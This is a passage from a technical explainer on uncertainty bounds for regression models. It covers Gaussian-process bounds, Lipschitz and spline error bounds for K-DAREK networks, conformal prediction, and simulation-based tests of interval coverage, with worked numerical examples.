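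A continuous range contains infinitely many inputs, so this formula no longer works. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2022) describes a solution that Lederer and colleagues published in 2019. They bound the error on a finite grid, then use a limit on how steeply functions from the Gaussian process can change to cover the gaps between grid points.

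Other proofs treat f as a fixed function instead of a random draw. They require a limit B on its norm in the kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, a space of functions built from kernel-shaped bumps. The norm is small for functions that are smooth relative to the kernel and large for functions that wiggle more. With an amplitude of σ_f = 1, a single kernel-shaped bump of height 2 has a norm of 2.

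If the measurements contain no noise, the half-width is B · σ(x). The prediction is a weighted sum of the values of f at the training inputs xᵢ, with weights wᵢ. In this space, f(x) equals the inner product of f with the kernel function k(x, ·), so the prediction error is the inner product of f with k(x, ·) − Σ wᵢ k(xᵢ, ·). The norm of this second function is σ(x), and an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two norms, so the error is at most B · σ(x). For example, let f be the bump of height 2, centred at 0 with length-scale 1, and suppose that the only measurement is at x = 1, where f is 1.21. The model predicts 0.74 at x = 0, so its error is 1.26, which is within the bound of 2 × 0.795 = 1.59.

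With noisy measurements, the multiplier needs another term because the weighted sum also adds up the noise. *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) bounds this accumulated noise with an inequality that does not depend on the number of dimensions of the function space, which can be infinite. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) calls the earlier bounds by Srinivas and colleagues for this setting "quite loose" and replaces their assumption of bounded noise with a weaker one, that large noise values are about as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) adds another inequality and compares earlier ones on criteria that include whether they allow the noise level to differ between inputs. These results do not give a developer the value of B, and measurements cannot give an upper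 limit for it, because f may wiggle between the measured points.

### When the hyperparameters are unknown

Both kinds of proof also assume that the length-scale is correct, and widening the bounds by a fixed multiplier does not protect against every wrong length-scale. In the one-point example from the previous section, a mistaken length-scale of 3 gave a half-width of only 1.30, compared with 2.45 for the correct length-scale of 1.

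Capone and colleagues deal with this by considering a range of length-scales:

1. They start with a prior distribution over the length-scale and update it with the training data.
2. They find a shortest value ℓ′ and a longest value ℓ″ between which the length-scale lies with probability 95%.
3. They calculate σ(x) with the shortest value, which normally gives the widest interval.
4. They multiply σ(x) by a factor large enough to cover every length-scale in the range.

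With a single input variable, the factor in the last step is

√(ℓ″/ℓ′) · (√β + 2‖y‖/σ_n)

where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared observations and σ_n is the standard deviation of the noise. The term with ‖y‖ is there because the prediction itself may use the wrong length-scale. It can be very large. Take one observation of y = 2, a noise variance of 0.1, length-scales from 1 to 3 and √β = 3. The factor is then 1.73 × (3 + 12.6) ≈ 27, so the guaranteed half-width is 27σ. More observations make ‖y‖ larger still.

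Capone and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical factors are too conservative to be practical. They instead set β = 2 for all methods, a common choice in safety-critical applications, which gives a half-width of √2 · σ ≈ 1.41σ. Their experiments therefore test the use of a short length-scale without the multiplier that the proof requires. The table gives the violation rates. The "fully Bayesian" model averages over many plausible hyperparameters.

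| Data | Training points | Ordinary Gaussian process | Fully Bayesian | Capone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| Boston house prices | 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| CO₂ at Mauna Loa | 50 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| CO₂ at Mauna Loa | 300 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Wine quality | 200 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Wine quality | 1,000 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |
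| Sarcos robot arm | 5,000 | 98% | not run | 2% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 10,000 | 97% | not run | 1% |

If the errors were Gaussian and σ correct, a half-width of 1.41σ would fail 16% of the time. The ordinary Gaussian process failed far more often than this on the house prices and the robot arm, and far less often on the wine. The new method never did worse, as expected, because it makes the same predictions and its intervals are normally at least as wide. Capone and colleagues do not list the widths beside the violation rates. The large gap between the two methods' violation rates on the robot arm suggests that a plausible change of hyperparameters can widen the intervals enormously.

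Capone and colleagues counted violations against noisy observations, but their formula for σ(x) covers only the uncertainty about f. This mismatch raises the violation rate, and the effect grows with more training data. That may be why the rate on the Boston data rose for all three methods as the training set grew from 50 to 450.

### A guarantee from models trained on separate data

One can also prove coverage for an average of several models. Avanesov (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification for distributed regression*, splits the training data into P separate parts, trains one model on each and averages their predictions. Avanesov then repeatedly draws P of the models at random with replacement and averages those. The spread of these averages determines a band that should contain f at all of a preselected set of inputs simultaneously. Unlike the members of a typical deep ensemble, these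 models share no training data, so the differences between their predictions reflect how much the predictions depend on the sample.

The proof still requires the models' shared error to be small compared with the random error of their average. Suppose each model's prediction has a standard deviation of 0.5 and all of them are 0.1 too low, perhaps because they all smooth over the same peak. With 25 models, the average has a standard deviation of 0.1, and a nominal 95% interval at one input contains f only 83% of the time. With 100 models, trained on four times as much data in total, the standard deviation falls to 0.05 and the coverage to 48%. Avanesov therefore smooths each model less than would be best for accuracy, which reduces the shared error but makes the individual predictions noisier.

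### Bounds from a limit on steepness

To derive a Lipschitz bound, let L be the Lipschitz constant of f, and suppose that the model's prediction f̂ obeys the same limit. Let τ be the training input nearest to x, at distance d. The error at x then has three parts:

- f(x) differs from f(τ) by at most L · d.
- f(τ) differs from f̂(τ) by at most some amount e.
- f̂(τ) differs from f̂(x) by at most L · d.

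Adding them gives the nearest-point bound:

|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ 2L · d + e

With L = 10 and d = 0.1, the true function can change by up to 1 between τ and x, and the prediction can change by up to 1 in the opposite direction, so the error bound is 2 + e. Ataei and colleagues set e to the largest possible noise, which is correct if the model passes exactly through the measured value at τ. Otherwise, e must also include the model's distance from that value. With Gaussian noise, which has no largest possible value, the bound holds only with some probability.

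A developer can get much narrower bounds by also limiting how sharply f bends. A *spline* is a curve made of polynomial pieces that meet at points called *knots*. Suppose that a polynomial P of degree k agrees with f at k + 1 knots τ₁, …, τₖ₊₁, and that the (k + 1)-th derivative of f never exceeds M in size. Then

|f(x) − P(x)| ≤ M / (k + 1)! · |x − τ₁| · … · |x − τₖ₊₁|

The proof takes a few lines. Fix an x that is not a knot and consider the function

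g(t) = f(t) − P(t) − c · (t − τ₁) · … · (t − τₖ₊₁)

with the number c chosen so that g(x) = 0. Then g is zero at x and at all k + 1 knots, which makes k + 2 zeros. Between any two zeros of a smooth function, its derivative must also be zero somewhere. So the first derivative of g has at least k + 1 zeros, the second at least k, and the (k + 1)-th at least one. At that last zero, P contributes nothing because its degree is only k, and the product contributes c · (k + 1)!. The (k + 1)-th derivative of f there must therefore equal c · (k + 1)!, which means that c is at most M / (k + 1)! in size. Since g(x) = 0, the error at x is c times the product of the distances.

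For f(x) = 10 cos(x), no derivative ever exceeds 10. With knots 0.5 apart, the bounds halfway between two knots are:

| Bound | Half-width |
|---|---|
| Nearest-point bound | 5 |
| Straight lines (k = 1) | 0.31 |
| Cubic pieces (k = 3) | 0.015 |

Far from the knots, the cubic bound can become larger than the nearest-point bound. For example, with four knots spaced 1 apart, the cubic bound is 150 and the nearest-point bound is 60 at a distance of 3 beyond the last knot. Ataei and colleagues therefore use whichever bound is smaller in their work on spline networks.

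A trained spline usually misses the measured values at its knots. The total error is then at most the interpolation bound plus the size of a polynomial drawn through the errors at the knots. This polynomial can oscillate, so Ataei and colleagues also offer a version of the bound that joins the sizes of the errors with straight lines. This version is less sensitive to noise, but the proof does not cover it. For example, if the errors at four equally spaced knots are −1, 1, 1 and −1, a cubic through them reaches 1.25 in the middle, while the straight lines through their sizes stay at 1.

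### How K-DAREK bounds a whole network

DAREK (distance-aware error for Kolmogorov networks) applies this reasoning to networks made entirely of splines, with knots taken from the training data. Its successor, K-DAREK, has only two blocks. The first passes each input variable through its own small dense network and sums the results into a set of features. The second passes each feature through a spline and sums the outputs to give the prediction. Spectral normalization limits how steep the first block can be.

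To bound the error of the whole network, Ataei and colleagues suppose that the true function also has two blocks, f(x) = h₂(h₁(x)), and compare them with the trained blocks ĥ₁ and ĥ₂. Let u₁ be a bound on the error of the first block, u₂ a bound on the error of the second, and L₂ the Lipschitz constant of h₂. There are two ways for the prediction to go wrong. The first block may pass on the wrong features, and h₂ can magnify their error by a factor of at most L₂. The second block may also make an error of its own on the features that it receives. Together these give

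|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ u₂(ĥ₁(x)) + L₂ · u₁(x)

The spline formula gives u₂. For u₁, Ataei and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz constant of the first block by the distance to the nearest knot. Suppose there is one input variable, L = 10, and each block has a constant of √10 ≈ 3.16. If the nearest knot is 0.2 away, u₁ = 0.63. The second block can magnify this to 2.0, so if u₂ is 0.3, the total bound is 2.3.

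This calculation leaves out a factor of two. By the nearest-point argument, even if h₁ and ĥ₁ agree at the knot, they can move in opposite directions between the knot and x and end up 2 × 3.16 × 0.2 = 1.26 apart. The bound of 0.63 is valid only if 3.16 limits the slope of the difference between the two blocks.

### Assumptions inside the network

A developer may know how steep f is, but the formula requires the steepness of h₁ and h₂. Nobody observes these blocks separately, and infinitely many pairs of blocks combine to give the same f. K-DAREK gives each block the constant √L, so that the two constants multiply to L. It also assumes that all of the error at the knots comes from the splines and divides that error equally among them.

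Equal division can assign constants that are too small, because two steep blocks may combine into a gentle function. Suppose the first block has a slope of 10 up to x = 1 and 0.1 after that, while the second has a slope of 0.1 wherever the first is steep and 10 wherever it is flat. The whole function then has a slope of 1 everywhere, so equal division assigns each block a constant of √1 = 1, a tenth of the block's steepest slope.

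Ataei and colleagues tested five ways of dividing the constant in DAREK. Giving every part the full constant produced the fewest violations but very wide bounds. Equal division came third, and they preferred it because it is simple and quick. They say using the full constant for every part guarantees a valid bound. In the example above, however, the full constant is also 1, so the guarantee would hold only if f had another decomposition, with flatter blocks, that also fits the trained network at the knots.

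DAREK has another problem when there is more than one input variable, which Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026) describe in *Draining Fictitious Knots*. The method measures the distance to the nearest knot separately for each variable. With knots at (−1, 0) and (1, 2), it also treats (−1, 2) and (1, 0) as knots, because each of their coordinates matches one from the data. The interpolation part of the bound falls to zero at these "fictitious knots", even though nobody has measured f there. In general, m knots in n dimensions produce mⁿ − m fictitious ones, so five knots in two dimensions produce 20.

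A bound of zero at such a point cannot be right in general. For example, the functions f(x) = x₁ and f(x) = x₂ − 1 both equal −1 at (−1, 0) and 1 at (1, 2), and neither has a slope greater than 1. But at (−1, 2) the first equals −1 and the second equals 1, so any prediction there is wrong by at least 1 for one of them.

To correct this, Ataei and colleagues add a minimum bound proportional to the distance from the nearest real knot. In a test with two input variables, the share of test points where the bound grew with this distance rose from 84–87% to more than 99%. They describe the correction as a heuristic, and its size depends on a setting that the developer chooses. With that test's setting of 0.03, the corrected bound at (−1, 2) in the example would be 0.03, but it needs to be at least 1.

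Ataei and colleagues analyse this problem only for DAREK. But the first block of K-DAREK also finds the nearest knot separately for each variable, and they note that these knots may come from different training examples. The block's contribution to the bound can therefore fall to zero at fictitious knots in the same way.

### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

In most applications, nobody knows the Lipschitz constant L either. Ataei and colleagues estimate it from the training data as the steepest slope between measured points. If the measurements contain no noise, this estimate can be too low but never too high, because L is the steepest slope between any two inputs and the training data include only some of those pairs.

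How far the estimate falls short depends on the function and the spacing of the training points. For f(x) = 10 cos(x), the true Lipschitz constant is 10. Two points 0.25 apart on either side of the steepest place give a slope of 9.97, and two points 3.8 apart give about 5.0. The error is tiny for a smooth function with plenty of data. For a function with a narrow spike, it can be arbitrarily large if no training point falls on the spike, and it can't be detected from the data. Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor helps with moderate errors, but no factor is large enough for every spike.

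Noise can instead make the estimate too high. If two inputs are 0.01 apart and noise makes their measured values differ by 0.5, the measured slope between them is 50, even if f is flat. An estimate from noisy data may therefore be too high or too low, and a developer cannot tell which without knowing more about f.

Ataei and colleagues tested what happens when the constant is too small. They trained K-DAREK on 10 cos(x), added 5% Gaussian noise to the training and test data, and calculated the bounds with all or part of the original constant. (Their text calls the original value the true constant, while their table calls it an estimate.)

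| Share of the constant used | Violation rate | Average half-width | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | 8.98 | 0.583 |
| 50% | 6.6% | 2.32 | 0.582 |
| 10% | 44.5% | 0.52 | 0.582 |

The predictions were equally accurate in all three cases, so the extra violations came from the narrower bounds. At 10% of the constant, the average half-width was smaller than the typical error. The bounds shrank faster than the constant, and halving it cut their width by almost three quarters. This is probably because a smaller constant also compresses the features, which brings the knots closer together, and the cubic spline formula multiplies four of the distances between knots.

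Even with the full constant, 1.5% of the test points fell outside the bounds. Ataei and colleagues attribute this to the added noise, which is plausible, since no finite bound can contain every value of Gaussian noise. Avoiding violations also required wide bounds. Their average half-width was 8.98, about 15 times the typical error, and the function only ranges from −10 to 10.

### Split conformal prediction

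*Conformal prediction* needs no kernel and no Lipschitz constant, and it works with any regression model. In its most popular form, split conformal prediction, the developer sets aside some of the data to measure how large the model's errors are. Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, describe the standard procedure, which for a nominal level of 1 − α is:

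1. Divide the data into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Train the model on the training set only.
3. Calculate the absolute error |y − prediction| for each calibration case.
4. Sort these errors and find the one with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
5. For a new input, report the interval from prediction − q to prediction + q.

With 99 calibration cases and a nominal level of 95%, the rank is 0.95 × 100 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 2.4, every interval has a half-width of 2.4.

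This works because, if a new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors (ignoring ties). The interval contains the new y if its error is among the 95 smallest, which has a probability of exactly 95%. The coverage doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A poor model has larger calibration errors and thus gets wider intervals.

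The calibration set must be large enough. For a 95% interval with 10 calibration cases, the required rank is 0.95 × 11 = 10.45, which rounds up to 11. There is no 11th error, so the only interval with guaranteed coverage is infinitely wide. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration cases, and with exactly 19, q is the largest error.

The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. A set that happens to contain unusually small errors will produce intervals that are too narrow for all later predictions. With 99 calibration cases, long-run coverage has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across sets, so a developer could easily get 93% or 97%.

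Setting data aside for calibration leaves less for training, which can make the predictions worse and the intervals wider. *Full conformal prediction* uses all the data for both, but it has to retrain the model for each new input with every candidate value of y, which is impractical for a large neural network. Tailor and colleagues train the network once and estimate how adding the new case would change its weights. Their intervals adapt to the input and are often narrower than those from split conformal prediction. However, the proof covers only the exact procedure, and the approximate intervals reached their nominal coverage in most tests but not all.

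The key condition is that the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. Independent draws from the same population are exchangeable. Exchangeability can fail if circumstances change, for example if an engineer calibrates a model in summer and uses it in winter. It can also fail if an algorithm chooses its own inputs, as in the search for the warmest spot in a building, because the chosen inputs are no longer typical of the population. A uniform Gaussian-process bound remains valid in such a search, as long as its assumptions are true, because it holds at all inputs at once.

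### Why conformal prediction does not cover f

The calibration errors are differences between predictions and noisy observations, so the guarantee is about y. If the noise is symmetric, the guarantee also limits how often the interval misses f. When f(x) lies above the interval, there is at least an even chance that y does too, and the same is true below. The violation rate for f is therefore at most twice the rate for y, so a 95% interval for y contains f at least 90% of the time. In practice it usually contains f more often, because it is wide enough to allow for noise.

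Even this weak guarantee requires an assumption about the noise. Suppose a sensor reads 1 too low 98% of the time and 49 too high the other 2%, so its average error is zero. A model that learns the most common reading will predict f(x) − 1, where f(x) is the true value. With 99 calibration cases, the 95th smallest prediction error will usually be zero, which shrinks the interval to the single point f(x) − 1. That interval contains the reading y 98% of the time but never contains f(x).

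### Why conformal prediction does not cover every input

The procedure above gives every interval the same width, although some inputs may be harder to predict than others. Suppose the prediction errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for 90% of inputs and 4 for the remaining 10%. With plenty of calibration data, the 95% intervals have a half-width of about 2.9. They contain y 99.6% of the time for the easy inputs but only 53% for the hard ones.

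Developers can reduce this unevenness by dividing each calibration error by a good estimate of how difficult the case is, which makes the intervals wider for difficult inputs. But the guarantee still applies only to average coverage. Barber and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee coverage for every input only if its intervals are infinitely wide on average.

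A finite data set can miss any sufficiently small region, so a method that guarantees 95% coverage at every input, for any data whatsoever, must give intervals of infinite expected width. If a tiny region around an input x₀ contains one in a million of the population, a data set of 1,000 cases has a 99.9% chance of containing nothing from it. A second population could be identical except that y is always close to a billion in this region. When the data miss the region, they are the same for both populations, so the method has to give the same interval at x₀. To guarantee 95% coverage for the second population, the interval must include a billion at least 94.9% of the time, even when the data come from the first. The same is true for any other number, so the expected width is infinite.

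A Lipschitz constant rules out this second population, because f could not jump to a billion and back within such a small region. A kernel makes such a jump extremely unlikely. Methods that make these assumptions can therefore guarantee coverage at individual inputs, provided the assumptions are true.

Without them, a developer can still guarantee coverage for groups large enough to calibrate separately. The doctor whose ranges were always wrong for patients under 25 could collect at least 19 calibration cases from that age group and calculate a separate q from those cases. The 95% guarantee would then apply to patients under 25 as a group, though still not to each individual patient.

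## How can coverage of the true function be measured?

Split conformal prediction calibrates on observations because most real data sets contain nothing else. The same limitation makes function intervals hard to test. The test data give y at each input but not f(x), so a tester cannot tell whether a violation comes from a bad interval or from noise.

Suppose a model predicts f perfectly and gives every prediction an interval with a half-width of 0.1. If the observations have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 16% of them fall inside the interval. A tester with only the observations would therefore count about 84% violations, even though the interval always contains f(x).

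The opposite error is harder to notice. Suppose the noise is the same and the model's errors in predicting f have a standard deviation of 0.2, which the model underestimates as 0.05. Its 95% observation intervals have a half-width of 1.96 × √(0.25 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.98 and contain 93% of observations, which most testers would accept. Its 95% function intervals have a half-width of 0.098 and contain f(x) only 38% of the time. If the model also overestimated the standard deviation of the noise as 0.536, coverage of y would be 95%, but coverage of f would still be 38%.

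Training can produce this cancellation by itself, as with the deep ensemble whose noise outputs absorbed its errors. *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* (2026) describes a similar effect in networks that learn a whole distribution for y. Before they overfit, these networks smooth over details of f, and the resulting error appears as extra noise variance. Their coverage of y stays approximately correct.

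Researchers can avoid this problem in special cases. A researcher who trains a network to imitate a noise-free computer simulation, like the car-crash models discussed earlier, can run the simulation to get f(x). In a laboratory, a researcher may be able to estimate f(x) by measuring the output at the same input many times and taking the average. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 625 measurements has a standard deviation of 0.02, which is small enough to check a half-width of 0.1. But few data sets contain hundreds of measurements at one input, and some measurements, such as the sale price of a house, can't be repeated that many times.

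When the true function is unknown, coverage of the measured values y is only a rough substitute. *Uncertainty quantification in model discovery by distilling interpretable material constitutive models* (2025) measures coverage for Gaussian-process intervals around the stress in a deformed material. In a synthetic test, it counts how often the intervals contain the true stresses. For experimental data, it has only measured stresses, so it calls the result an estimate of the true coverage. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how large the noise is relative to the intervals.

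### Four measures of coverage

Sluijterman and colleagues recommend testing on simulated data. The researcher chooses f and the noise, so f(x) is known at every input, and can generate as many data sets as needed. Sluijterman (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning Models*, a doctoral thesis that contains a revised version of the paper, defines four measures:

| Measure | Which interval | Should contain | Averaged over |
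|---|---|---|---|
| PICP | Observation interval | New y | Test inputs, for one trained model |
| CICP | Function interval | f(x) | Test inputs, for one trained model |
| PICF | Observation interval | New y | Repeated simulations, at one input |
| CICF | Function interval | f(x) | Repeated simulations, at one input |

Confidence interval coverage probability (CICP) is the fraction of test inputs at which the intervals from one simulated data set contain the true function value f(x). Confidence interval coverage fraction (CICF) is the fraction of simulated data sets for which the interval at one test input contains f(x), so it estimates pointwise coverage. PICP and PICF are the same measures for prediction intervals and y. An ordinary real data set is enough to calculate only PICP, because it is a single data set and f is unknown.

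For PICF there is no need to draw new observations, because the researcher knows the noise distribution. If it is Gaussian with standard deviation σ(x), an interval from L to U contains a new y with probability

Φ((U − f(x)) / σ(x)) − Φ((L − f(x)) / σ(x))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With f(x) = 2.2 and σ(x) = 0.5, an interval from 1.1 to 2.9 contains y with probability Φ(1.4) − Φ(−2.2) ≈ 91%. PICF is the average of these probabilities over the simulations.

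The full procedure is:

1. Choose f, the distribution of the inputs and the noise.
2. Simulate a test set and use the same one for every method.
3. Simulate a training set, train the model and calculate its intervals. Repeat this 100 times with new training sets.
4. Calculate PICF and CICF at each test input.
5. Calculate the average width of the intervals and their *Brier score*, which is the average over test inputs of (coverage fraction − nominal level)².

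The Brier score penalises intervals whose coverage is correct only on average. If 90% intervals contain the true function 100% of the time at half the inputs and 80% of the time at the other half, their average coverage is exactly 90%, but their Brier score is 0.01. Intervals that contain it 88% of the time at every input have slightly worse average coverage but a much better score of 0.0004. The square root of the score is a typical distance between the coverage and the nominal level, which is 10 percentage points in the first case and 2 in the second.

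### What one trained model can show

The straight-line example from the first section shows why Sluijterman insists on retraining the model many times. Let f(x) = ax with a true slope of 2, and suppose one training set gives an estimate of 2.1 with a standard error of 0.04. The 95% interval for the slope runs from 2.02 to 2.18 and misses 2, so the function intervals miss f(x) at every input except zero. At x = 5, the interval runs from 10.1 to 10.9, but the true value is 10.

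If the intervals from each training set contain the true function at either every test point or none, a perfect 95% procedure has a CICP of 0% for one training set in 20 and 100% for the other 19, so a thousand test points are no more informative than one. A tester who sees no violations cannot conclude that the intervals are well calibrated, since a procedure with a true coverage of only 80% would give the same result for four training sets in five.

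Neural networks and Gaussian processes are more flexible than a straight line, so their CICP usually lies in between. But their errors at neighbouring inputs tend to be similar, so a dense grid of test points can make a result look much more reliable than it is.

PICP has a milder version of this problem. Sluijterman fitted a straight line to 25 simulated points, calculated 80% observation intervals with the textbook formula, which is exact in this case, and tested them on 500 new points. Over 500 repetitions, PICP ranged from 58% to 92%. The limited number of test points accounts for a standard deviation of only about 2 percentage points, so most of the variation must come from the training data. An estimate of the noise from 25 points is imprecise, and if it is too low, all the intervals are too narrow.

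Sluijterman concludes that nobody can test the quality of an interval on a single data set. This is true when judging the method that produces the intervals, so a developer choosing between Gaussian processes and ensembles for future projects needs the repeated simulations. Someone who will use one trained model and never retrain it needs to know the share of inputs at which that model's bounds hold, whether or not its training set was typical.

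### Bootstrap ensembles and dropout compared

Sluijterman applied the procedure to a *bootstrap ensemble* and to *concrete dropout*. The bootstrap ensemble consisted of 50 small networks, each trained on a random resample of the training data. Its function interval depends on the spread of the networks' predictions, and its observation interval adds a single noise variance, which Sluijterman estimated from 150 extra data points. Concrete dropout is a version of Monte Carlo dropout that learns the dropout rate during training and outputs a separate noise variance for each input. Each prediction used 100 passes through one network.

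The first experiment used the function f(x) = (2x − 1)³, with inputs spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The training and test sets each had 1,000 points. PICP was close to the nominal 80% or 90% for both methods in all 100 simulations, so either method would have passed an ordinary test. CICP varied widely between simulations and was often far from the nominal level. The bootstrap's function intervals were often too wide. Sluijterman expected this because the intervals use the spread of the individual networks, while the prediction is the average of all 50. The very uneven pointwise coverage described in the first section also comes from this experiment.

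The second experiment shows that average coverage can favour the wrong method. Sluijterman changed the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1 + x², so it rose from 0.1 in the middle to 0.35 at the ends. The average PICP of the bootstrap's 90% intervals was slightly closer to 90% than that of the dropout intervals. But the bootstrap's Brier score for PICF was 0.011, ten times dropout's 0.0011. These scores correspond to typical distances from the nominal level of about 10 and 3 percentage points, respectively. In the original version of the experiment, which used ordinary Monte Carlo dropout, Sluijterman and colleagues reported an average PICP of 86% for the bootstrap and 83% for dropout, with Brier scores of 0.011 and 0.005.

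The assumption of constant noise is enough to account for the bootstrap's whole problem. Averaged over all inputs, the noise variance is about 0.039 (a standard deviation of 0.198). A model that predicts f perfectly but uses this standard deviation everywhere has 90% intervals with a half-width of 0.33. These contain 99.9% of observations at x = 0 and only 65% at x = ±0.5, but the average is 90%, so the problem does not show up in PICP. This idealised model's Brier score is about 0.012, almost the same as the bootstrap's.

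Sluijterman's third experiment returned to constant noise but used a training set with few points near x = 0. On one data set, the 80% observation intervals contained 83% of observations for dropout and 75% for the bootstrap. Dropout also had the better *log-likelihood* (0.14 against 0.12), a score for how much probability a model gave to the values that occurred. But dropout's function intervals were narrower near x = 0 than where data were plentiful, when they should have been wider. The bootstrap's intervals did widen near x = 0. Sluijterman suspects that dropping parts of the network changes its output little there, which would resemble the one-weight model in the section on dropout, where the spread at zero was always zero.

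Log-likelihood can be misleading even for observation intervals, because it improves with accurate predictions as well as correct widths. Sluijterman compared two hypothetical methods for predicting values from a Gaussian distribution. The first had a good estimate of the mean but a standard deviation that was 10% too small, and the second had a mean that was 5% too high and a larger standard deviation. The first had a slightly better log-likelihood (−3.109 against −3.110), but its 68% intervals had 57% coverage, against 67% for the second.

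### Smoothing splines and coverage across the function

Statisticians encountered the difference between average and pointwise coverage of f decades earlier, with smoothing splines. In 1983 Grace Wahba proposed intervals for f based on a Bayesian model. These intervals are closely related to Gaussian-process intervals, since a smoothing spline is the posterior mean under a particular Gaussian prior. In simulations, they had the "across-the-function" coverage mentioned above.

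In the university lecture *Bayesian Confidence Intervals*, Wahba (2016) gives five simulated examples with 100 data points each. The intervals contained the true function f at 91, 87, 91, 100 and 100 of the points, which gives five CICP values with an average of 94%.

This success is surprising at first because a smoothing spline is biased. It cuts off peaks and fills in valleys, so an interval based only on random error would be too narrow. Wahba's explanation is that the Bayesian model's average variance is close to the spline's average squared error, which includes the bias. Nychka studied this explanation in 1988 and later proved that Wahba's estimate of the average variance converges to a quantity proportional to the expected average squared error.

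An example with invented numbers shows why the average coverage is close to 95%. Suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 0.2 at each of ten inputs, and the spline is also 0.4 too low at one of them, where f has a peak. The average squared error is 0.04 + 0.16/10 = 0.056, so the 95% intervals have a half-width of 1.96 × √0.056 ≈ 0.46. This is wider than necessary at the other nine inputs, where the intervals contain f 98% of the time. At the peak they contain f only 63% of the time, which brings the average to 94%.

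Wahba stresses that the property holds only when the amount of smoothing is close to the amount that minimises the average squared error. *Coverage Properties of Confidence Intervals for Generalized Additive Model Components* found coverage close to nominal in simulations of models that add several smooth curves together, except when a true curve was nearly a straight line.

More data do not always improve coverage at difficult inputs. *Supremum Norm Posterior Contraction and Credible Sets for Nonparametric Multivariate Regression* (2014) tested a function with a sharp bend at x = 0.3. Pointwise coverage there was zero at every sample size tested, for both Bayesian and non-Bayesian intervals, probably because the function was much smoother elsewhere. The automatic choice of smoothing suited the rest of the curve and flattened the bend. Reducing the smoothing can improve coverage, but too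 little smoothing makes the intervals wide and wiggly. In 1,000 simulations for *Inference for penalized spline regression* (2017), the usual amount of smoothing gave the worst coverage and no smoothing gave the best.

There is a theoretical reason to expect good average coverage of f from splines, and perhaps from Gaussian processes with well-chosen hyperparameters. No comparable argument exists for the spread of a deep ensemble.

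### Turning real data into simulated data

A curve such as (2x − 1)³ is far simpler than most practical problems. Sluijterman therefore suggests basing simulations on real data, and demonstrates this with the Boston house prices:

1. Train a *random forest*, an average of many decision trees, to predict the prices. Use its predictions as the true function f.
2. Calculate the difference between each real price and the forest's prediction.
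3. Train a second forest to predict the squares of these differences. Use its predictions as the true noise variance.
4. Keep the real inputs, and draw a new price for each house from a Gaussian distribution with this mean and variance.

Repeating the last step gives as many data sets as necessary, with realistic inputs and a known f. Sluijterman used 366 houses for training, 100 for testing and 40 for estimating the noise. The comparison also included quality-driven ensembles, which learn the limits of an observation interval directly and have no function interval. The results for 80% intervals were:

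| Method | Brier score for y | Average width for y | Brier score for f | Average width for f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.027 | 12.3 | 0.147 | 4.92 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.032 | 7.2 | 0.15 | 3.04 |
| Quality-driven ensemble | 0.024 | 9.6 | – | – |

PICP was fairly close to 80% in most simulations for all three methods. But at individual houses, coverage of y typically differed from the nominal level by 15 to 18 percentage points. For f the typical difference was 38 or 39 points, and on average the function intervals of both methods contained f less often than the nominal level.

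The same approach works for time series. Sluijterman trained a random forest to predict the monthly number of airline passengers from previous months, then generated 100 artificial series by feeding its predictions, plus noise, back into it. Coverage for both dropout and the quality-driven ensemble fell as they predicted further ahead, which a single average would have hidden.

If a data set is extremely large, a researcher can avoid simulation by dividing it into one test set and 100 separate training sets. This gives real observations and real repetitions, but the true function f remains unknown, so the method can test only observation intervals.

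### How far simulated results carry over

Sluijterman acknowledges that an invented test function may not represent real problems. Basing the function on real data reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, as the two versions of the Boston experiment illustrate. In the original version, Sluijterman and colleagues limited the forests to a depth of 3 instead of 15, which makes f much simpler. Dropout seemed far better than the bootstrap, with a Brier score for f of 0.042 compared with 0.147. In the revised version the two methods are equal. The type of dropout also changed, so forest depth may not be the only reason for the different result.

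The score of 0.042 is also less impressive than it looks, because an infinitely wide 80% interval always contains f(x) and has a Brier score of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Dropout's function intervals in that version were more than twice as wide as the bootstrap's and contained f(x) too often.

Each decision tree in the forest predicts a constant value within a region and jumps at the border, so f has many small steps. Smooth models cannot follow these steps exactly, so an ensemble of trees would probably have an advantage that it might not have on real prices. The simulated noise is probably also too small, because the recipe compares the forest with the prices it was trained on, which a deep forest fits more closely than new ones. Predicting each price only with trees that were not trained on it would correct this.

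Researchers can also draw f from a mathematical family. *Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear ℓ^2-regularized least squares* (2025) tests neural-network intervals on a fixed function from the function space of a Matérn kernel, a common choice for Gaussian processes, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. This is a reasonable test of a neural network, but in a comparison between model families it would favour a Gaussian process with the same kernel, because its kernel would be right by construction.

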